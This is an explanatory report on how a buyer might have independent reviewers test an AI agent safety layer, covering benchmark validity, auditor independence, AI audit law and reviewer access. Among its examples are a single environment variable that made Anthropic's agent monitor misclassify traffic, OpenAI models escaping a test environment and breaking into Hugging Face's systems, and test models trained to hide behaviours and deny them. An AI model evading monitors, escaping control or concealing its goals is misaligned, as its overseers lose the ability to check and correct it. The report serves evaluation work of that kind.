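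The reviewer can look for the difference by changing one detail at a time. Replacing a supplier's bank account with a fraudster's should lower the score sharply, while changing the date or wording of the invoice should hardly affect it. The reviewer should also have people who can't see the scores label a sample of real actions. The share they call harmful should fall as the score rises. Silent mode may provide the best evidence, because the reviewer can compare the scores with the payments the buyer later had to recover.

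Evidence of this kind is often missing even from academic work. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, from leading conferences. About 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because when two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it can't show whether vendors do better or worse.

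A benchmark with "safety" in its name may in fact measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested for this with 26 chat models. It combined their results on twelve tests of abilities such as mathematics and common sense into a single capability score, weighted so that the models differed on it as much as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. The paper then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

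MT-Bench, a conversation test used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the capability score, where 1 means an identical order. Capability tests had an average correlation of only 0.68 with one another. A developer could therefore improve its MT-Bench result by training a bigger model and advertise the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

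Desai and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with a wider study of 56 benchmarks, of which they kept 48 for the main analysis. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models differently, and those for bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with ability tests than with one another. In one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ as their only bias result when they release a model.

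The benchmarks may agree only weakly because "bias" covers several separate things, so weak agreement doesn't prove that they are bad. In the same study, benchmarks that use a language model to grade free-text answers resembled one another more than benchmarks of the same concept did. If a language model computes the vendor's integrity index and a similar model labels test cases as harmful, the two may agree because they make the same errors.

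### Connecting the claim to the evidence

Even a valid index would support only part of the claim that the buyer's agents are safe to use. To see which part, the reviewer can draw up a small tree, in which an argument divides the main claim into smaller ones and each of those has its own evidence:

- Claim: with the layer on, the agents' mistakes cause no more than one harmful action every ten months.
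  - Argument: a harmful action can take effect only if it bypasses the layer, gets too high a score, or goes ahead despite a block.
    - No action bypasses the layer. Evidence: every payment in the bank's records matches an entry in the layer's log.
    - The layer rarely gives a harmful action a high score. Evidence: the 2,000 fresh cases and the payments that differ in one detail.
    - Nothing overrides a block. Evidence: access records, and the reviewer's attempts to switch the layer off from an agent's account.

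The vendor's 2,000 cases test only whether harmful actions get high scores. The vendor has offered no evidence that actions can't bypass the layer or go ahead despite a block. The reviewer should also question the argument itself, because the tree has no test for harmful actions that take another route. For example, an agent might email a clerk, who then makes the payment by hand. Judging whether a full safety case is sound takes more work, but even this small tree shows where the gaps are.

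Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) sets out a real argument in a similar way. Its section on sabotage by the company's own models makes numbered claims, starting with expectations based on earlier models and then turning to tests of the models' alignment. Six months later, Anthropic corrected the section on chemical and biological weapons because it had overlooked a whole group of users.

### When a sound part sits in an unsafe system

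Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about a whole system drawn from examining a part or a simplified version of it. Anthropic's correction concerned an error of this kind. Its classifiers are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that these filters had never run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and the roughly 50,000 people with access generated some 133 million exchanges.

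A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so there were no records that might have exposed the problem. Even a thorough test of the classifier wouldn't have exposed it, because the fault was in where the classifier ran.

Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had written on the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from adversarial testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the adversarial tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. That is plausible, although the search could find only what Claude Sonnet 5 recognised as dangerous.

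Anthropic also said that the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. It now says its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company has since raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the change applies to chemical and biological weapons that aren't novel.

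The hypothetical buyer might have a similar gap if an old month-end program paid some invoices without going through the layer. If 1% of all actions bypassed the layer this way, and harmful ones did so as often as harmless ones, one harmful action a month would get past even a perfect layer, ten times as many as the claim allows.

### How aviation treats new designs

No authority has written requirements for an integrity index, but aviation regulators have a procedure for designs that their rules don't yet cover. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that its rules are inadequate for a "novel" or "unusual" feature of an aircraft, it issues special conditions, which are extra requirements meant to make the feature as safe as the ordinary rules would. The manufacturer helps develop these conditions, but the FAA makes the final decision on them.

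Boeing told the FAA in 2004 that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries in its new 787. The FAA reviewed its battery rules and found that they didn't sufficiently cover several ways such batteries can fail. In 2007 it issued nine special conditions, about four years before it approved the aircraft. A buyer of a safety layer could similarly write its own requirements into the contract before installing the product.

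Special conditions did not prevent the 787's batteries from failing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) covers a fire in a parked 787 in Boston on 7 January 2013. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on a flight in Japan. Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would vent, or release its contents under pressure, about once in 10 million flight hours. Cells vented in both incidents, and the whole fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right and the failures independent, the chance of two so early would have been about 1 in 74,000. Two incidents are enough to reject Boeing's estimate, but too few to establish the true rate.

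The estimate was based on about 14,000 industrial cells from the same manufacturer, GS Yuasa, none of which had failed. In its analysis, GS Yuasa didn't examine whether those cells operated in conditions similar to an aircraft's. The hypothetical vendor's 2,000 cases may have the same weakness.

Boeing also assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would make only that cell vent, without fire, but in Boston overheating spread from one cell to the other seven. Boeing had relied partly on a 2006 test in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into a cell of a pre-production battery. The cell smoked, and its neighbours got warmer but didn't vent. Unlike the batteries in the aircraft, the test battery wasn't grounded. JTSB, Japan's transport safety board, concluded that this was why the overheating hadn't spread in the test, and that Boeing shouldn't have relied on the test to leave internal short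 circuits out of its safety assessment.

Boeing's safety assessment didn't state the assumption explicitly or justify it, and neither Boeing's reviewers nor the FAA's noticed the problem. The NTSB also found that FAA guidance didn't clearly explain how to trace each special condition to the test or analysis meant to satisfy it. A claim tree does that tracing, and it would help most if the vendor also wrote down each assumption and what would happen if it were wrong.

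Boeing's repair included a steel enclosure around the battery and a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft, so passengers would be safer even if a battery failed again. The buyer could similarly limit its losses by having the bank enforce a daily cap on payments, in case the vendor's 99.9% figure turned out to be as wrong as Boeing's estimate.

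## Choosing the reviewer: independence, competence and the rules for auditors

Once the vendor and the buyer have agreed on a testable claim, someone has to try to disprove it. Passing an independent test justified 79% confidence in the vendor's layer because the tester let through only 10% of bad layers. A reviewer who hopes for more work from the vendor might let through 40%. Out of 1,000 layers, 270 good ones and 280 bad ones would then pass, so a pass would justify only 49% confidence.

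### How a reviewer comes to depend on the developer

The developer usually chooses and pays the reviewer, which can distort the result even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose the developer asks three reviewers for a preliminary view and commissions a report only from one who favours the safety layer. Each reviewer wrongly favours a bad layer 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them will favour a bad layer, and the buyer's confidence in a layer that passes falls from 79% to 61%.

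Bond sellers could shop for ratings in much this way before the 2008 financial crisis, as Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. She wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that leading AI companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, to a fund that would select and pay the assessors.

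The money would still come from the developers as a group, and Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start the fund. An independent non-profit would run it, but might hesitate to hire an assessor whom all its donors dislike. Assigning reviewers at random would prevent anyone from choosing them, but could select someone who can't do the job. The hypothetical vendor has no fund to pay into, but it could place a fixed fee in escrow and let the buyer draw a name at random from a list of qualified reviewers.

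Pooled funding doesn't help a reviewer who needs the developer's permission to test the next version. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's new law on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing about "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

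One remedy is to settle renewal before the work starts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends written, multi-year access terms, and uses Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents as an example. Kenya's access came through the exercise, and the public record doesn't show how long it lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. A drawback of long terms is that reviewers and developers grow familiar with each other. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators to reduce this. But each new team would have to learn the vendor's integrity index from scratch, which makes rotation more expensive for a novel framework than for an ordinary one.

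Hiring several reviewers makes it harder to punish any one of them, though somebody has to pay for overlapping work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September about evaluators who work inside AI companies, asks companies to hire several evaluators and let them make their disagreements public. More than 200 people have signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several organisations that would do the evaluating.

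A developer can also get a favourable report by narrowing the scope of the review. In the vendor's case, a reviewer might test only obvious frauds and correctly report that the layer stopped them all. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may take such a report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's company sells AI assurance, so it gains when customers demand more thorough reviews. To prevent this misreading, the reviewer should base the scope on the deployment claim and list whatever the tests leave out. This costs more, and a reviewer who bills by the day has a reason to keep widening the scope, so the buyer should agree on a ceiling first.

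If the developer can veto publication, the public sees only the good results. The open letter therefore proposes giving reviewers full editorial control. Developers could ask for redactions for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The letter also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Editorial control exposes the developer to a reviewer's mistakes. The contract can reduce that risk by giving the developer two weeks to point out factual errors and the right to publish a reply alongside the report.

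Individual assessors can have conflicts of interest that their employers don't. Koivula and Tlaie mention assessors who still hold shares from a former job at an AI company, and assessors who later take a job at a company they assessed. A cooling-off period restricts moves between assessors and AI companies, but assessors still have to sell or disclose any shares they hold. The restriction also shrinks the already small pool of assessors, because many people who understand these systems learned about them by working for the developers.

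### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

The strongest evidence on these remedies comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain industrial plants to have environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

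The new system assigned auditors to plants at random, instead of letting plants choose them, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in their smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The regulator therefore learned almost nothing from an audit. Of every 100 plants, 41 were within the limit and auditors cleared 93, so a clean report raised the chance that a plant was within the limit from 41% to at most 44%.

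Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time became more truthful only at the plants under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

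AI developers likewise choose and pay most of their reviewers, so the trial is a good reason to distrust that arrangement, but it is a poor guide to how much a reform would help. The researchers changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so nobody can tell which change had the most effect. Gujarat also had many interchangeable auditors, while few teams can review a novel AI architecture. Its plants cut their pollution partly because a regulator could penalise them, whereas the hypothetical vendor risks only losing customers. A second reviewer of an integrity index may also have no agreed limit to measure against, unlike an engineer who remeasures a chimney against the same legal limit.

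The rewritten claim removes that last difference because it counts bad payments. The buyer could have a second team recheck 200 of the reviewer's 2,000 cases, chosen at random after the reviewer submits the results. A layer that misses 1% of harmful actions would miss about 20 of the 2,000. To report fewer than six misses, the reviewer would have to hide at least 15, and the second team would have about an 80% chance of rechecking at least one of the hidden misses. The recheck adds perhaps a tenth to the cost of the tests, and a reviewer who expects it has less reason to hide anything.

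### Putting together a competent team

An independent reviewer who doesn't understand the layer is no use to the buyer. Avani Desai says a review needs two kinds of experience. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither background alone qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. Jefferson Public Radio reports that guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for adding experts on matters from privacy to mental health, and for audits to cover the incentives inside AI companies as well.

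Few firms employ all of these people. The buyer can work out which skills it needs by going through the claim part by part:

| Part of the vendor's claim | Who can judge it |
|---|---|
| No payment bypasses the layer | A security engineer, and an accountant who can match bank records to the layer's log |
| The layer rarely passes a harmful payment | Fraud investigators to label the cases, and a statistician to design the sample |
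| A skilled team finds no attack that works twice | Testers with a record of breaking into AI agents |
| The index measures harm | A specialist in measurement who has no stake in the index |
| The evidence supports the conclusion | An assurance professional |

One of them should lead the team and sign the opinion, so that someone is accountable for gaps between the specialists' work. Services that combine these skills are starting to appear. The accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC have announced a joint service that pairs an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Both organizations have a commercial interest in its success.

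When a framework is new, the people who know the integrity index best work for the vendor or used to. Without them the team would have to guess how the index works, but letting them judge it would compromise the team's independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a usable compromise from medicine, which two American heart associations apply to the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panellist with ties to a relevant company may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect. The vendor's engineers could similarly explain the index and answer the team's questions, then leave before the team deliberates.

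Credentials are weak evidence that a team can review something new. The buyer can learn more by planting ten faults in a test copy of the layer (for example, a payment route that skips it) and counting how many a candidate team finds in two days.

### The rules as they stand in December 2026

Several rules now apply to AI auditors or the companies that hire them, but they cover different parties and only some are binding.

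| Rule | Whom it covers | Outside review required? | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 standard | Evaluators that adopt it | No | Published 4 December 2025 |
| White House accord | Six AI companies | Promised, but not by law | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |
| California's SB 813 | Auditors who want a state designation | No | Criteria due 1 May 2027 |
| California's AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | No | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
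| Illinois's audit law | Frontier AI developers | Yes, annually | From 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Makers of high-risk AI systems | For some systems | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |

None of these rules would require the hypothetical vendor to hire an outside reviewer. It isn't one of the six companies and doesn't develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), and a layer that checks invoice payments is probably not high-risk under EU law. The buyer will have to put its requirements in the contract. It can borrow wording from the existing rules, but they have gaps that the contract would need to fill.

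AEF-1 is the most detailed on independence. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and includes a checklist for the evaluator to fill in. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published it. The non-profit Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum, has begun to use it, as have other members including METR. Under AEF-1, the developer may not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including shareholdings, and state whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

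Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, found several gaps in this. The employment question misses someone who left the developer last month or has an offer from it because it covers only current jobs, whereas the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. AEF-1 allows a competitor to control an evaluator, as long as the evaluator discloses any stake the competitor holds. No question on the checklist covers a sibling's shares.

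Some of these gaps have already mattered in practice. When METR assessed Anthropic before the company's stock market flotation, one evaluator was discussing a job there, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report, which is how Bak-Coleman knew of them. A former OpenAI employee also worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention the earlier job. Bak-Coleman doesn't show that any of these ties changed a finding, but readers can't judge whether they did without knowing about them. The buyer should therefore add a look-back period and a question about job talks to its own version of the checklist.

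California became the first US state to regulate who may audit AI when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. *AB 1405* (California Legislature, 2026) bars an unregistered person from selling or conducting a "covered" AI audit from 2029. Auditors may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have extended the job ban for 12 months after the audit, but no such period appears in the legislature's summary of the final law.

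According to Mondaq, a legal news site, auditors also may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the matter under audit. Each report must cover the audit's scope, results and limits, as well as remedies for any deficiencies, and auditors must keep their records for ten years. But the report goes to the audited company, and the provisions Mondaq describes include no general duty to publish it. An audit is "covered" only if it examines controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so a private review of the vendor's 99.9% claim would probably fall outside these rules. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules.

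California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026) adds a voluntary tier of state-designated auditors, called independent verification organisations. They must show expertise in assessing AI risks and report each year on matters such as their methods and funding. The law leaves the state's Government Operations Agency to define that expertise. It also leaves some doubt about what a company gains from an audit. An early draft would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care if it was sued. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, and Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear.

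On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. It now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on the auditor registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order also convened four experts, whose report Newsom released on 18 November. They want the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters reports that they also recommend licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those who lack independence or skill, and ask the state to consider assigning auditors to companies itself. Assigning auditors would bring California close to the Gujarat system, but the legislature would have to pass new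 laws to adopt the recommendations.

Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reports that Illinois goes further than California by requiring frontier developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits from 2028. A compliance audit can verify that a company followed its safety plan without validating the plan itself.

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company can sell a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the maker assesses its own system. Government-approved outside bodies assess some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

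Separate EU rules cover the most powerful general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, reports on a proposal to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission's AI Office wants evaluators to be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July and raised questions about how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office warns that its views may still change, so evaluators can't yet be sure how much independence will be enough.

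The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the least specific of all. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines the companies later accepted. By 31 December 2026, each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first committee meeting to review compliance.

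The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The National Law Review observes that it also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, which methods to use or whether anyone must publish the results. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that helped design its controls, limiting the review to one minor product and keeping the results private.

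### Two objections to compulsory audits

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that when the law requires an assessment, organisations tend to do the minimum, and assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. The Center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools, but whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

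Bauer-Kahan replies that voluntary testing can also be a performance to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Siegel-Singh would have evaluators share their work so that other evaluators can judge its quality. Evidence from Gujarat supports O'Shaughnessy's worry and both replies. Audits there were compulsory but nearly worthless under the old system, and became much more truthful when new rules changed who chose the auditors and who checked them. A legal duty to hire an auditor achieves little unless the law also determines who chooses the auditor and who checks the auditor's work. The White House accord leaves both decisions to the companies.

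The other objection is that auditors write the rules in their own interest. AIQA Global (2026), which sells ratings of companies' AI governance, published six principles for judging assurance providers, though its chairman said they were not the company's "competitive moat". Avani Desai of Schellman wants minimum qualifications for assessors, which Schellman presumably meets. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces financial and staffing ties between the AI Evaluator Forum's members and the AI industry.

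Auditors answer that weak rules let careless competitors undercut them, as one argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). The argument is self-interested but sound, because a vendor that wants only a pass will hire whoever sells it most cheaply. But strict rules can shut out competent newcomers, and Desai concedes that costly assurance could also shut out smaller developers.

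It helps to ask what the people proposing a rule would lose under it. The open letter proposes that companies give evaluators secure funding and the same access as senior staff. Evaluators would benefit from both, though a good review needs them too. AEF-1 has no rule against assigning reviewers who recently worked for the developer. Such a rule would prevent the Forum's members from assigning some of their best-informed people. California's legislators, who don't sell audits, put a 12-month version of that rule into law.

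## Giving the reviewer access while protecting trade secrets

A vendor that agrees to a review will probably first offer the interface its customers already have, which takes a proposed action and returns "blocked" or "allowed". Some faults don't show up through that interface. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read when they start) made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

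The hypothetical vendor still has good reasons to keep some details secret. A competitor who learned how the integrity index works could copy it, and a fraudster who learned the blocking threshold could write invoices that score just above it. The vendor and the reviewer therefore have to agree on which secrets the reviewer needs to check the claim and how to keep them confidential.

### Three kinds of access and three levels

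*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into model access, information and time. Model access ranges from black-box to white-box. Information covers the training data, the deployed system's settings, the developer's own test results and the details of its safeguards. Time matters because a developer can share many documents without giving the reviewer enough time to read them.

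The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the Code doesn't specify what access each of these involves. They propose an access level for each, based on their own reading, and warn that the levels will change as practice does. The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

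The Code doesn't bind the hypothetical vendor, and Charnock and colleagues wrote for tests of dangerous abilities in the most advanced models. Their levels still make a useful menu once somebody has translated them for a layer that checks payments:

| Level | What the reviewer gets | What the reviewer can check | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Inputs and outputs, safety filters switched on or off, a description of the safeguards and their measured performance, at least 20 business days | The miss rate on new cases, the share of harmless actions blocked, and what the layer adds to ordinary controls | Whether the index measures harm, and why the layer missed a case |
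| AL2, "the state of the art" | Also the filters' response to each input, the running settings, a detailed account of the developer's test methods, and the ability to retrain the model | Whether scores track harm or only unusualness, and whether the vendor's test method was sound | Whether the vendor tuned the layer to its own 2,000 cases |
| AL3, "more innovative" | Also all internals, filter thresholds, safety datasets, full test reports, and more than 20 business days | Whether the vendor tuned the layer to its cases, and how easily a fraudster could push a score over the threshold | Whether every payment at the buyer's site goes through the layer |

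Even at AL1, the reviewer can turn the filters on and off, which many vendors would consider a special favour. Without that switch, the reviewer could count the bad payments that got through but couldn't tell whether the layer or the buyer's payment caps stopped the others. No level covers the last cell of the table, because it requires access to the buyer's own systems and bank records, which only the buyer can grant.

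Twenty business days would be tight for reviewing this vendor's layer. The rewritten claim gives a skilled team two weeks to attack the layer, which is half of that time. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests, and testing a novel index requires both. But a longer review gives the vendor more time to change the layer before the results are ready.

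### The access request

An architecture has parts that a model doesn't, such as rules, thresholds and people who approve exceptions, and it leaves a trail of decisions behind it. Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, and let them interview staff about whatever nobody wrote down. For the hypothetical vendor, the request might look like this:

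| Item | What the reviewer does with it | How to limit exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A test copy in which each part of the layer can be switched on and off | Measures what each part adds | The vendor supplies a locked copy without source code |
| The index score and the deciding rule for every test action | Checks whether low scores go with harm | Only the reviewer's account shows them |
| The blocking threshold and rule set, with the dates of all changes | Looks for gaps, and for changes made after a bad result | The reviewer reads them at the vendor's office |
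| Logs of blocked and allowed actions from the buyer's month in silent mode | Matches them to the bank's records | The buyer removes suppliers' account details |
| Known failures, customers' complaints and the fixes | Repeats each failure on the current version | The vendor removes customers' names |
| The 2,000 cases, the results of every run, and the data used to develop the layer | Looks for overlap between the cases and the development data, and for unreported runs | The reviewer compares them on the vendor's machines |
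| Interviews with two engineers and someone from customer support | Asks how the layer fails and how customers get round it | The reviewer signs a confidentiality agreement, and no manager attends |
| Thirty business days and a contact who answers within two | Reruns tests and follows up surprises | The vendor sets the dates |

The switches in the first row can show how many of the vendor's cases test a given component. For example, the layer might check a list of known fraudulent accounts before it computes a score. If the reviewer turns the index off and the list alone still stops 1,900 of the vendor's 2,000 cases, only the other 100 test the index.

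The logs record nearly a million allowed actions a month, including any harmful ones the layer missed. If it missed 17, a random sample of 1,000 allowed actions would have less than a 2% chance of including one. The reviewer should instead start with payments the buyer later had to recover and actions that scored just above the threshold.

It helps to agree on the list early. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They could not query the main model involved. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance. After seeing the limits of the first set of transcripts, the researchers asked for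 a fuller set and received it. A contract should allow such requests.

Developers and evaluators disagree about who should have to justify a request. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends providing only the minimum information necessary, and says assessors should show that they can keep secrets before they receive any. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving evaluators whatever they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share. The second rule is more workable here because the vendor knows what is in its files, while the reviewer can't show that a document matters before reading it. Tying each requested item to a part of the claim still gives the vendor something specific to object to.

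### How much deeper access changes the findings

Researchers study this question with auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and see who can find it. In the best-known game, by Marks and colleagues (2025), the fault was a hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered it, while a team limited to an API, an interface for sending inputs and receiving outputs, did not. This is good evidence that API access can be insufficient, but weaker evidence that access to the weights made the difference, because the successful team also had the training data and either might have revealed the objective. The hypothetical vendor may be much more willing to share its development data than its model.

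Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see. One task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditors, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor can estimate this difference from the model's outputs alone, and the same is true of a miss rate. To check the vendor's claimed miss rate, the reviewer should therefore prefer another 2,000 test cases to access to the layer's internals.

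In another task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.50), however many queries they made. Seeing the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and seeing all the internal layers brought it to about 0.69. The raw score gave the largest single gain and is the easiest thing for a developer to reveal, which is a good argument for the second row of the access request.

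The last task was to detect lies told by four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals, the auditors' average AUC was 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and one internal layer, it was 0.92, and further layers added almost nothing. Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access can't replace another. The average results support this, although for one of the four models extra transcripts did make up for the missing internals. But the auditors had practised on a single type of lie. On new types, the AUC of those with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some types deeper access lowered the AUC. A reviewer with full access can therefore build a detector that performs very well on the kinds of faults it has already seen but much worse on new ones.

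*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a reviewer can get without access to a model's internals. The study used 56 models, each trained to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess when asked. An AI agent investigating them through ordinary chat identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised that to between 52% and 58% by using a second model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the model under investigation. Tools that read or altered the internals helped with some models, but one of them cut the success rate to 22.3%. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by now, and a stronger investigator might make better use of internals.

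The winning tools needed more access than a customer gets. They could write the beginning of the model's answer or send text without the usual chat format, and many commercial interfaces allow neither. For the vendor's layer, the equivalent would be letting the reviewer submit any action in any form, including actions the buyer's agents would never produce.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes, such as understating the risk for one group of patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could see only the models' predictions, and it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. These models were not hard to search, since a script written by people who knew the three kinds of flaw found all 24. The models used just 25 facts about each patient, whereas a fault could be in far more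 places in a layer that reads whole invoices and email threads. GPT-6 Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those were real but small, and 15% of the 1,089 weren't in the model at all. A reviewer could run a similar search on the vendor's layer in an afternoon, but might then need a week to confirm the findings.

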